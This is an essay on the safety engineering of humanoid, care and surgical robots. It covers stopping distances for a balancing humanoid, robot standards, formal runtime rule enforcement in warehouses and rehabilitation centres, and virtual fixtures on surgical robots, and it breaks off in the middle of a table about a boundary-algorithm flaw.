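So far these are the company's own statements. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The video shows one encounter, which the company chose. Agility expects to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and to begin general sales by the end of that year. Digit 5 still has to ship and obtain certification, as techAU points out.

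Agility is aiming for what it calls cooperative safety, which means that a robot can work near people without a barrier between them. Collaborative safety goes further and covers a person and a robot handling the same object at the same time. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, drew this distinction in an interview with Tech Briefs and said that no humanoids were cooperatively safe. The company's chief executive has since said, in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, that Agility has solved the problem. The press release contains both a promise of work close to people without the usual barriers and a weaker claim that the design reduces dependence on barriers.

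The release also cites more than 65,000 hours of operation. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report. So although those hours are good evidence of how often the robot breaks down, they are rather poor evidence of how it behaves when someone approaches.

### Why a balancing robot cannot simply switch off

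Engineers usually make a machine safe by cutting the power to its motors. On most industrial arms, springs then press the brakes shut, so the arm stays where it is. A wheeled robot rolls to a halt or brakes in the same way, and it stays upright because its center of mass is above the area between its wheels. The robot itself reaches a safe state without relying on software, but some hazards remain. For example, a gripper that needs power to hold a box may drop it.

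A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture. If they lose power, the knees fold. Locking the joints would not keep it upright in the middle of a step, when the robot's weight is often not above the foot on the ground.

A simple model shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a weight on a stiff, weightless pole of length L that pivots at the floor. For small angles, a robot that starts at rest with a lean of θ₀ will after t seconds lean by

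θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t · √(g/L))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². With the weight 1 m above the floor, a lean of 2 degrees grows to 23 degrees within one second. The robot then falls on whatever is beside it.

*Humanoid Robot Safety*, from the motor supplier Synapticon, describes the same problem. It explains that Safe Torque Off, the standard function that removes a motor's turning force, does not work for robots on two legs, and that humanoid makers have no established safety architecture to adopt. Synapticon sells a replacement, but a two-legged robot does need motor force to stay upright. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) devotes a chapter to stability, and MIT Technology Review reports that the group considers it the main safety problem of humanoids.

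According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's Digit robot still had only a remote emergency stop by its third generation. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell when communication with the controller failed.

The next design added an onboard safety controller, a small industrial computer that could step in when the main software had a fault or made a bad decision. It also introduced a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power at once. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, from heise online, explains that Digit's motors stay on until the robot can stop without falling over. The Robot Report lists the controller's safety functions at performance level d, the second-highest grade.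 To stop for a person, however, even a highly reliable controller needs something to detect that person first. Agility judged that the design did not protect people nearby well enough, and it kept every deployed robot behind barriers.

A balancing robot has two possible safe states. It can sit or kneel in a posture that it can hold without power, or it can stand still with its motors running. Standing still is quicker, but the safety argument then has to cover the balance software, the motors and the battery for as long as a person stays close.

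### How the safe state sets the distance

The rule that robot standards call speed and separation monitoring says how far away a person must be when the robot starts to respond. The required distance S is

S = v · (t₁ + t₂) + r + e

Here v is the person's walking speed, t₁ is the time the system takes to react, and t₂ is the time the robot takes to reach its safe state. The robot travels a distance r over both times, and e is an allowance for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. The standards split e into parts, one of which covers how far an arm or hand can reach into the monitored space before the sensor registers it.

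Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the value safety engineers conventionally use. The other numbers here are invented and do not describe Digit. The system reacts in 0.1 s. The robot walks at 1.0 m/s and takes 0.6 s to brake to a stop, so it travels 0.1 m before braking and 0.3 m while braking. It needs 2 s to stop walking and sit down. The allowance for error is 0.2 m.

| Response | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Allowance | Required distance |
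|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and stand | 1.12 m | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 1.72 m |
| Stop and sit down | 3.36 m | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 3.96 m |
| Sit down, with room for a fall on the way | 3.36 m | 0.40 m + 1.80 m | 0.20 m | 5.76 m |

Sitting more than doubles the distance, entirely because the person keeps walking for an extra 1.4 s. The robot walks no further than before.

The last row allows for a robot as tall as Digit 5 falling over at full length before it is seated. *POSITRON Whitepaper*, by Weisshardt, Fröhlich and Volpert, which describes a commercial safety system for humanoids, also sizes the protected zone by where the robot could fall instead of using a fixed minimum distance. If a fall is realistically possible, standing still beside a person isn't a safe state either, and the 1.72 m in the first row is too short. The required distance therefore depends on how reliably the robot can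 balance, and under reasonable assumptions it ranges from under 2 m to almost 6 m.

Slowing the robot down is the usual way to let people come closer, and it works well if the robot only has to stop. If it walks at 0.3 m/s and brakes equally hard, it halts in 0.18 s and the required distance falls from 1.72 m to about 0.7 m. If the robot has to sit down, the distance falls only from 3.96 m to about 3.6 m, because sitting down takes almost as long from a slow walk as from a fast one.

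The person and the robot both keep moving during detection, so at these speeds each additional tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the distance required. Waiting for a person to appear in three consecutive camera frames, to reduce false alarms, adds half a metre at ten frames a second. A model as slow as the one AEGIS uses to identify obstacles would be useless for this purpose. Digit 5 is to run its detection on an onboard computer from NVIDIA.

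Corners are the hardest case. If a person steps out 2 m from the walking robot, the robot has just enough room to stop, which takes 1.72 m, but not to sit, which takes 3.96 m. After allowing for the robot's own travel and the measurement error, the person has 1.4 m left to walk and arrives 0.875 s later, when the robot is less than halfway down. Most people would stop, but the calculation is meant to hold even for someone looking at a phone.

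A robot could respond in stages, first standing still and then sitting down if the person keeps coming. Tangermann reports that Digit 5 can stand still while someone passes or step out of the way. Responding in stages would avoid many unnecessary sit-downs. If a robot met 30 people an hour and sat down fully for each one, taking 15 seconds each time, it would lose an eighth of its working time.

### The distance rule in STL

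For the robot that stops and stands, the rule is

always (distance ≤ S implies eventually[0, 0.7] stopped)

The 0.7 s window is the reaction time plus the braking time. For a robot that sits down, the rule requires "seated" instead of "stopped", and the window is 2.1 s. This rule still holds when a person walks up to a parked robot, unlike "always more than 0.3 m", because it only requires the robot to respond in time.

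The rule also allows a short proof that the robot has stopped by the time the person can touch it. When the distance is S, the sensors measure 1.72 m between the person and the robot. In the next 0.7 s the two can approach each other by at most 1.52 m, and the measurement may be wrong by 0.20 m. Together these equal the measured 1.72 m.

The proof assumes that the sensors detect the person at S or earlier, that the robot brakes as well as it did in tests, even on a dusty floor with a full load, and that the person moves no faster than 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 2.1 m in 0.7 s and reaches the robot while it is still moving. The rule also does not cover a person who walks into the robot after it has stopped.

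Agility could instead have permitted contact and limited its force, as makers of small collaborative arms do, but this approach is unattractive for a robot that lifts heavy boxes. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that a blow to the throat could seriously injure someone even at a fraction of the force needed to carry a 15 kg bag.

### What the standards cover

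Three published standards cover robots that share a workplace with people, but none was written for machines that fall over when they lose power. Two further documents are meant to cover those machines.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots, chiefly arms, and the workplaces built around them | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, such as automatic pallet carriers | Published |
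| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, with or without an arm (United States) | Published in parts from 2020 |
| ANSI/A3 TR R15.108 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance, including humanoids (United States and Canada) | Technical report in preparation |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance (international) | Project approved in May 2025, publication aimed at May 2028 |

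Part 1 of ISO 10218 sets requirements for what the manufacturer's robot must be able to do. Part 2 sets requirements for how the company that installs the robot must make the whole application safe, including the gripper, the workpieces and the layout. The separation formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a formerly separate document whose rules for people and robots sharing a space were incorporated into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

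ISO 3691-4 requires a driverless truck to detect people in its path and stop before it hits them. It also divides the site into zones and sets stricter conditions where a passage is too narrow for someone to step aside. R15.08 covers machines that don't fit neatly under ISO 3691-4, such as a mobile base carrying an arm, where the arm can reach beyond the zone that the base's scanners protect.

A humanoid has arms and moves around a building, so parts of all three apply. They do not specify what counts as a safe stop for a humanoid or how well it must keep its balance when a person bumps into it. R15.108 and ISO 25785-1 are meant to cover such questions. R15.108 will be a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no requirements of its own.

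According to its press release, Agility helps to lead both projects, which were still under development in September 2026. The company has more experience than most with humanoids in factories, and such committees depend on firms with that experience. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Other companies sit on the committees too, and Agility argues that a shared standard is better than each firm following its own private practice.

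If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will be on general sale about five months before the international standard comes out, and the first customers will have had it for about a year. Whoever certifies it will have to judge its balance and sitting posture from existing standards, drafts and a risk assessment.

### A fixed arm that already has a certificate

The same distance rule is much further along on a stationary machine. In February 2026, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified its MR-1 arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm, which is on sale, reaches 0.9 m, carries 5 kg and moves at up to 10 m/s without a fence. Built-in sensors detect moving objects within its range, and the arm adjusts its speed when something approaches. Mantis reports that all 47 of the arm's safety functions meet performance level d.

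Mantis calls the MR-1 the first fast, fenceless industrial arm to get this certification. The general idea of working without a fence is not new. ABB sells an arm with a laser scanner that slows or stops the arm when a worker enters the area and lets it return to full speed once the area is clear. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* describes another certified product, the SR-1, that also replaces the fence with detection.

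The separation formula is easier to apply to an arm because the arm can't travel farther than its reach. At 10 m/s it would cover a full metre in a reaction time of 0.1 s, which is more than its reach of 0.9 m, so an engineer can use 0.9 m instead of calculating the arm's travel. If the arm stops in 0.3 s (an invented figure), a person covers 0.64 m in the total of 0.4 s. With an allowance of 0.2 m, anyone more than 1.74 m from the base is out of danger, whatever the arm is doing. Only the gripper and the object in it add to that distance. A walking robot has no such boundary, because its base moves.

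The arm can brake to a safe stop at any point in a movement, so the slower it moves, the less distance it needs. Its sensors do not have to distinguish people from other moving objects, because it can slow down for all of them. Digit cannot slow down for everything it approaches, because it has to walk up to shelves and conveyors all day. The chief executive of Agility, its maker, says the robot must tell a person from a stone pillar. That requires a trained detector, which can also mistake a person for a pillar. Agility says developers must measure how often such a model fails and keep monitoring it once the robot is in use.

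Unlike Agility's announcement, Mantis's certificate shows that an outside body has examined a finished product. It covers the arm but not every use of it, so a customer who fits a blade to the MR-1 has to assess the new installation under Part 2 of ISO 10218.

### What an STL enforcer would add

Neither product needs temporal logic to keep its distance from people. The rule compares two numbers, which a conventional safety controller can do quickly and predictably. Formal rules become useful for the many other things that warehouse operators want their robots to do or avoid. The following examples are invented.

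**Order at a crossing.** A robot that shares a crossing with forklift trucks should wait if a forklift got there first:

always (forklift first implies ((always not in crossing) or ((not in crossing) until crossing clear)))

"In crossing" refers to the robot. As in SafeDec's ordering rule, the first alternative lets the robot comply by never entering, so a forklift left parked in the crossing does not cause a violation. A distance sensor cannot apply this rule, because the forklift may still be far enough away when the robot sets off.

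**Zones that depend on the task.** The site may allow an unloaded robot to use the pedestrian aisle but keep out one that is carrying a heavy box:

always (carrying implies not in pedestrian aisle)

The required distance S also depends on the robot's load. If a robot takes 3 s instead of 2 s to sit down when carrying a full box, S grows by 1.6 m. An enforcer that tracks the load can use the larger value only when needed.

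**Memory.** After someone has come close, the robot should not start moving again the moment they step back. One formula covers both the stop and the wait:

always (distance ≤ S implies always[0.7, 3] stopped)

If a person is too close at any moment, the robot must be at rest from 0.7 s to 3 s after that moment. It therefore stays still until 3 s after the last such moment, even if the person steps in and out several times. A balancing robot needs another rule of this type. Once it starts to sit down, it should ignore commands to walk until it is seated, because switching to walking halfway could make it fall.

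If a fixed camera covers the far side of the blind corner, the rule "always (near corner implies corner clear)" keeps the robot back until the camera shows that nobody is coming. Adjusting the robot's speed could not solve this problem when its only safe state is sitting.

Such rules suit warehouses better than homes because existing equipment supplies many of the terms. The gripper registers whether it holds a box, and the floor plan marks the aisles. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that Digit can exchange signals with other makers' mobile robots through Agility's cloud system and the other maker's. These signals may arrive late or not at all, so the rule's author can define "crossing clear" as false whenever no recent signal has arrived, and base the distance rule on the robot's own sensors.

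Enforcing rules like these is not new. Safety controllers have timers, laser scanners can switch between protective zones, and fleet software has managed traffic between warehouse vehicles for years. For three or four fixed rules, a formal language is probably not worth the effort. It becomes more useful as the rules multiply and the robot takes on tasks that nobody listed when it was installed, because rules spread across timers, scanner settings and fleet software are hard to check against each other. If the rules are written as formulas, a program can check them for contradictions before the robot starts work.

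Some rules will conflict. Suppose the site adds a rule that a robot must leave the crossing within 10 s of entering it. If a person then stands next to the robot, the distance rule requires it to stay where it is, and it misses the deadline. An enforcer that looks ahead, like the one by Yüksel and Aksaray, could keep the robot from entering unless the way out is free. But it cannot predict that someone will walk up to the robot once it is in the crossing, so whoever writes the rules must also decide which one takes priority, and here it should be the distance rule.

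That priority suggests two layers. The certified function measures distance and makes the final decision on stopping or sitting down. The STL enforcer works above it and can only forbid movements that the certified function would have allowed. If the enforcer contains a mistake, the robot may wait at an empty crossing or carry a box down the wrong aisle, but it will still stop for a person. This works only if no command from the enforcer can delay a stop or, on a robot that balances, interrupt one that has begun.

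## Rules of conduct for a care robot in a rehabilitation centre

The two-layer warehouse design uses its formal rules only to forbid movements. A robot that looks after patients also needs rules that require it to act, such as calling a nurse when someone is hurt, so its enforcer must be able to insert actions.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with this power called SLEEC@run.time. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The system is designed for a humanoid robot in an imagined rehabilitation centre, where patients with diabetes must follow a strict diet and a training programme. The robot demonstrates exercises, counts repetitions with its camera, brings meals and reads heart rate and glucose trends from each patient's smartwatch.

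Nine rules govern the robot's conduct. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they cannot eat yet, unless their glucose is low. In that case, it gives them a snack that fits their diet and informs the nurse.

### If, then, unless, in which case

Every SLEEC rule starts with a default, "if this condition holds, then do this". It may be followed by exceptions, each written as "unless another condition holds, in which case do that". A rule can be limited to certain times, such as during training, and the action it requires can have a delay or a deadline. The researchers wrote the rules themselves in this restricted English, which avoids the errors language models make when they translate free text.

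The exercise rule applies during training and has three exceptions:

| | Condition | Order to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| If | the patient is not exercising | show the next exercise after one minute |
| Unless | the patient did too few repetitions | encourage the patient |
| Unless | the robot has already encouraged the patient | ask on the tablet how the patient wants to go on |
| Unless | the exercises have caused a physical problem | announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse |

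Each exception overrides the line above it, so the robot reads down the list until it reaches a false condition and obeys the line before it. For conditions C₀ to C₃, the robot carries out order i when C₀ to Cᵢ are all true and Cᵢ₊₁ is false.

Suppose a patient should do ten repetitions. The table shows five situations in which the patient has stopped exercising, so the first condition is true in all of them.

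| Situation | Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all ten | no | no | no | next exercise after one minute |
| Stopped after six | yes | no | no | encourage |
| Stopped again after encouragement | yes | yes | no | ask on the tablet |
| Stopped again, with a painful knee | yes | yes | yes | suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| Finished all ten, with a painful knee | no | no | yes | next exercise after one minute |

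In the first four situations, the robot responds more strongly as the problem gets worse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session and call a nurse when a patient had only lost motivation.

The fifth situation shows the drawback of that choice. The patient has hurt a knee but completed every repetition, so the robot never reaches the exception about injuries and moves on to the next exercise. If a patient gets hurt on the third repetition before the robot has encouraged them, the robot responds by encouraging them. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program, but a strained knee may not be severe enough for that program to react, and the exercise rule does not reliably cover it either.

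The mealtime rule has the same structure. By default, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently. If they are in REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams), it lets them sleep and informs the nurse. If they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse. Under the formal definition, this last exception covers only patients who are also in REM sleep, although in plain English it seems to cover every patient at risk. A patient at risk who is awake therefore only gets a reminder.

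*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the language in which the outermost exception whose condition is true seems to prevail, whether or not the conditions of earlier exceptions are true. In that version, the nurse would hear about every patient at risk and every painful knee. Two systems can therefore execute the same English sentence correctly and still behave differently.

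A separate rule for injuries would also close the gap in the exercise rule. The exercise rule's first condition would then have to exclude injured patients. Otherwise, the robot could receive orders to suspend the session and show the next exercise at the same time.

### From written rules to orders

A compiler turns the SLEEC rules into an abstract state machine, a program whose state is a set of named values. At each step, the machine evaluates all the rules on the current values and makes the resulting changes together. Each rule becomes a chain of "if" and "else if" tests. Vague terms get exact definitions; for example, "too warm" means 26 °C or above. The output lists the robot's abilities, such as "alert nurse" or "close door", and marks as true the ones it must now use.

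Before the robot starts work, engineers can run the machine on random inputs and check that certain combinations never occur, such as orders to open and close the same door. They can also look for rules that no situation could trigger.

While the robot works, the enforcer runs a loop that engineers call MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge). For the patient with the painful knee, it works as follows:

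1. The monitor collects sensor data and turns them into conditions, such as "too few repetitions".
2. When a condition changes, the enforcer runs one step of the state machine, which both analyses the situation and selects the orders.
3. The executor translates "suspend the session" and "alert the nurse" into tasks that the robot's own software can perform.
4. The robot's task manager carries them out in place of the tasks it had planned.

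An order from the enforcer may have to wait until the robot can safely change tasks. Unlike SafeDec and AEGIS, which check each action the main program proposes, the enforcer in this loop sends orders. This suits "alert the nurse" better than "do not wake the patient", because a prohibition holds only if the enforcer's order replaces what the main program was about to do.

### What the tests of SLEEC@run.time showed

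De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases by assigning random values to the conditions in the nine rules. For each case, they worked out the correct orders from the logical definition of SLEEC rules. The enforcer gave the correct orders in all 750 cases.

This is good evidence that the system translates and executes the rules faithfully, but not that they are the right rules. Showing the next exercise to a patient with a painful knee counts as a correct result because the rule specifies it. The paper assumes that the rules are complete and calls a situation "ethics-respectful" when no rule is triggered, so its claim to enforce ethical principles depends on that assumption.

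In the tests, the researchers also used a small wheeled TurtleBot 4 in place of the care robot and fed in the conditions directly, partly so that the robot's own sensing would not affect the results. The tests therefore don't show how often a real robot would miscount repetitions or fail to detect that a patient was in pain.

The enforcer's orders reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a change in conditions, and always within 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, and most of the rest was spent passing messages between programs. These delays hardly matter when a nurse then has to walk down the corridor.

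To see how the delay grows with more rules, the researchers ran another 5,500 cases on 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules of 2 to 20 clauses, including the default. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. It was about 15 milliseconds for a set about the size of the largest in a published collection, which has 39 rules for a car. A rehabilitation centre could therefore add many more rules before speed became a problem.

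Four academic experts, all of whom had published research on SLEEC rules, reviewed the rules in interviews. De Sanctis and colleagues chose these experts by convenience. The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and their suggestions led to several changes. One expert proposed a rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of being tired, unless they prefer to exercise in silence.

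The experts disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's medical data without consent. Two saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy, and one saw it as only a legal requirement. The researchers adopted the legal view. The experts worked in computing and related fields, so the review did not include the nurses and patients whom the rules would affect.

The researchers demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user how to continue. The prototype did not implement delays or deadlines, so it could not wait one minute before the next exercise or alert the nurse if a patient had not woken within five minutes. The study did not measure whether patients exercised more, ate better or came to less harm.

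### A robot that must not call for help

The ALMI project shows how rules that are sensible on their own can conflict. Its prototype, a TIAGo robot with an arm on a wheeled base, helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta at home. It also calls for help in an emergency. The project chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Calinescu and colleagues use three of its rules as a worked example:

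| Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Mealtime | tell the user within 10 minutes | if the user is busy, remind them later |
| Smoke alarm | call emergency support within 2 minutes | none |
| Person on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | if the person does not agree, do not call for 4 minutes |

If the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, the third rule forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm then goes off at 12:01, the second rule requires a call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the rules. Software that compares rules in pairs can find this conflict before anyone builds the robot.

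Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The ban then ends at 12:01, and even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot has until 12:02 to make the call. But even when there is no fire, no rule would then stop the robot from making the call a minute after the user refused it. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would resolve the conflict without this side effect. The paper also describes giving the alarm priority while the robot is running.

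A second tool checks whether the rules, taken together, let the robot achieve its goals. It shows that the rules would prevent the robot from ever calling for help for an unconscious person, who cannot agree to the call. The revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a new ability to tell whether a person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether they respond.

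Engineers can also give this tool a list of outcomes that the rules must prevent. If the list included "a patient is injured and nobody alerts the nurse", the tool should show the gap in the exercise rule. It would miss any danger the engineers had not thought to list.

A third check compares the rules with a model of the robot's design. In the paper's example, engineers had programmed the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. When the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, it missed the four-minute limit for calling for help. SLEEC@run.time could send the order promptly, but the robot would still need to be able to interrupt its task. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate their process with examples and report no results from patients.

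### Conduct over a whole conversation

SLEEC rules are triggered by particular events, but a robot can treat someone badly through many small steps, none of which breaks a rule. For example, its advice may gradually become so long and frequent that the person stops listening. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) presents a framework for this problem called the Grounded Observer. A language model proposes what the robot will say, and a separate observer checks the proposal in the context of the conversation so far before the robot speaks.

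Each of the observer's rules, called overlays, has a tolerance, which is the largest shortfall the observer will accept. One of the paper's examples requires an empathy score of at least 0.50 whenever the user seems frustrated. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29, a measure like STL robustness with the sign reversed. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer rejects that reply but accepts one that scores 0.47, though it may still advise the model to show more empathy next time. With a tolerance of 0.01, it rejects both. After a rejection, the model tries again or the robot uses a prepared fallback.

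An empathy score is much less reliable than a distance measurement, and the researchers do not claim a formal guarantee. They acknowledge that enforcement may fail silently if the robot misreads a person's feelings or the social situation.

The team tried the framework in three settings, beginning with small talk. In *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024), the observer supervised GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. Without supervision, the model's replies became longer and less coherent as a conversation went on. In a text-based test, the observer let 106 of 250 replies through with advice for the next one, and made the model rewrite 14 others. To avoid long pauses, it required rewrites only some of the time, partly at random, so a poor reply could still get through.

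In the same study, 25 people talked to a small robot with and without the observer. Without it, 21 were dissatisfied with what the robot said, and one compared the conversation to talking to a wall. With it, 23 described the replies with words such as "natural" or "relevant". Another 100 people watched videos of five of these participants and rated the robot 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales when it had the observer. This is fair evidence that the observer improved the conversations, but the study did not test whether it prevented harm.

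The second setting was the home, where Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025), in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, gave 25 autistic adults a robot to practise small talk with for about a week. Over 2,114 conversations, the share that participants started themselves rose from 34% in the first session to 64% in the last, and the share of turns in which they made eye contact with the robot rose from 24% to 51%. These figures compare the same people's first and last sessions, so they can't separate the observer's contribution from practice or getting used to the robot.

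This robot also had a rule about when not to speak. It skipped the planned exercise if it detected two or more people and heard a live conversation rather than a television. Ramnauth and colleagues think such restraint was often the most important safety behaviour in the home.

In the third setting, a robot spent a month in a school room where staff take distressed children to calm down. The deployment was in New York City's public schools (Ramnauth, *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy*). One observer chose the activity, such as a breathing exercise or drawing, and others checked what the robot said during it. The robot sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on a distressing topic, which an ordinary politeness rule would forbid.

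The paper describes the school robot's design and the lessons from it, but gives no figures on whether children calmed down faster. It presents all three deployments as demonstrations rather than definitive validation.

The exercise rule has a little of this memory, since it depends on whether the robot has already encouraged the patient. But a patient who becomes more discouraged with each session would trigger none of the nine rules. An observer might detect the change if it could measure discouragement reliably.

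### Who decides when a patient refuses

Suppose the patient with the painful knee wants to continue. The robot still suspends the session, because the exercise rule's exception for physical problems overrides the one for the patient's wishes. De Sanctis and colleagues justify this by citing the patient's dignity and the need to avoid harm. In effect, they have decided in advance that a patient cannot choose to exercise through pain with this robot. A physiotherapist might have offered an easier exercise.

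Deciding such questions in advance has several advantages. A written rule applies to patients in the same way on every shift, and they can read it before they agree to use the robot. They can also object to it, which is hard to do with a decision that a nurse makes on the spot. Calinescu and colleagues propose a process in which users, lawyers, ethicists and regulators help write the rules, so engineers need not decide alone. A robot alone with someone at home may also have no member of staff to ask.

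One argument for staff discretion is that a refusal can mean different things. A patient who refuses a snack may not be hungry, or may be confused because their blood sugar is already low. A nurse who knows the patient can ask questions and judge whether the refusal is an informed choice. The ALMI rules treat a refusal only as a lack of agreement, and at first they did not account for someone who was unconscious.

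More rules would help only up to a point. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they say the people involved need better ways to agree on which values take priority. Ramnauth and colleagues conclude from the school deployment that staff must be able to review and override what a robot does.

Relying on staff discretion also has risks. The nurse may be busy with someone else, or may start to ignore alerts after getting too many. Staff may also override a patient's wishes for convenience. If the patient has asked the robot not to tell anyone, calling a nurse goes against that request.

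Whether a rule should settle a conflict or leave it to a person should depend mainly on what happens while the robot waits for an answer. One of the nine rules handles this well. If the room is too warm for exercise but the patient wants the door closed for privacy, the robot closes the door, does not start the session and alerts the nurse, who decides what to do next. Waiting only delays the session, so the robot does not need a rule that settles the conflict.

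After a fall, or when blood sugar is dangerously low, waiting can cause harm. A fixed rule should therefore determine what the robot does if nobody answers in time. In most cases, the robot should call for help. The patient's wishes can still shape that rule if staff discuss them while the patient is well. De Sanctis and colleagues note that a centre could adapt the rules to individual patients, and suggest that the robot and the patient might one day negotiate an order before the robot carries it out.

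The system also lets an administrator load new rules while the robot is running. A nurse's decision not to call for a particular patient one night could accidentally become a permanent rule. Any such change should carry an expiry date and the name of the person who made it.

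## Boundaries for surgical robots

A surgical robot can follow a simpler rule than a care robot, which may be alone with a patient and has to decide when to call a nurse. In an operating theatre the surgeon is already there, often with a hand on the instrument, so the robot's rule can be to keep the tip of the instrument inside a region the surgeon has planned. SafeDec's "stay inside" rule has the same form, but a surgical robot has to follow it to within about a millimetre.

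### Virtual fixtures

Engineers call these software limits virtual fixtures, after the workshop clamps and guides that hold a tool on course. Some guide the tool along a planned path. *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics* (2025) describes one that holds a drill on a planned axis and lets the surgeon control the depth. Others keep the tool away from areas it could damage. In *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots*, Li, Gordon and colleagues (2020) build the boundary from a surface model of the anatomy. Their software can check the tool against a model of nearly a million triangles 180 times a second. In skull-cutting experiments, operators followed the planned line more accurately and controlled the depth better with the fixture on.

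Surgeons already use virtual fixtures on patients. Stryker's Mako, a robotic arm, helps them cut bone for artificial joints. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Indications for Use* for the knee version describes its function as providing "software defined spatial boundaries". The FDA cleared a version of the knee software in February 2026 (FDA, *Mako Total Knee Application*, 2026).

*Robotic arm-assisted unicondylar knee arthroplasty resulted in superior radiological accuracy* describes a typical partial knee replacement with the robot. Software turns a CT scan into a three-dimensional model of the knee, and the surgeon uses it to plan the implant. During the operation, the surgeon attaches reflective markers to the thigh bone and shin bone and touches landmarks on each with a probe so that the software can match the bones to the model, a step called registration. The surgeon then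 removes bone with a rotating burr on the robotic arm. The arm warns the surgeon by touch, sound and image, and shuts down if the burr goes past the boundary.

The boundary is in the right place only if the registration is accurate. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* warns against pressing the probe hard into damaged cartilage. If the probe sinks in, the software places the bone slightly too deep, and the arm then confines the saw to the wrong region. The surgeon in *Kinematically aligned total knee arthroplasty via subvastus approach* therefore measures every cut with callipers before making the next one, and reports that the cuts are within 0.5 mm of the planned thickness.

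### An algorithm that failed where boundaries meet

Even with perfect registration, the control algorithm may let the tool cross the boundary. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) examined the control algorithm of an experimental robot at Johns Hopkins University for operations at the base of the skull. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

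The surgeon and this robot hold the tool together. The robot measures how hard the surgeon pushes and moves the tool at a speed proportional to the force. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted region with flat planes, each of which has a safe side. Further than a distance D from every plane, the tool moves freely. Closer than that, the software removes part of any motion towards the plane:

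new velocity = v − (1 − d/D) · (v · n) · n

Here v is the velocity the surgeon's push would produce, d is the distance to the plane, and n is an arrow of length 1, perpendicular to the plane and pointing into the safe side. v · n is the part of the velocity along that arrow. Halfway through the slow zone, the software removes half of the motion towards the plane, and at the plane it removes all of it. It doesn't change motion along the plane, so the tool can still slide across it.

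An earlier version had slowed the tool in every direction near a plane, even when the surgeon was pulling it away. It kept the tool inside the boundary in experiments, but the engineers replaced it because it was awkward to use. They knew the new calculation behaved irregularly where planes meet at an acute angle, but they did not know whether this mattered in practice.

A simple example with invented numbers shows that it does. Seen from the side, the permitted region is a wedge with a level floor and a ceiling that slopes down to the left until it meets the floor at 45 degrees. The instrument tip is touching the ceiling, and the surgeon pushes it left, towards the narrow end, at 10 mm/s. The software corrects the motion for one plane at a time.

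| Order of corrections | After the first | After the second | At the narrow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, then ceiling | 10 mm/s left | 5 mm/s left and 5 mm/s down | the tip goes through the floor |
| Ceiling, then floor | 5 mm/s left and 5 mm/s down | 5 mm/s left | the tip goes through the ceiling |

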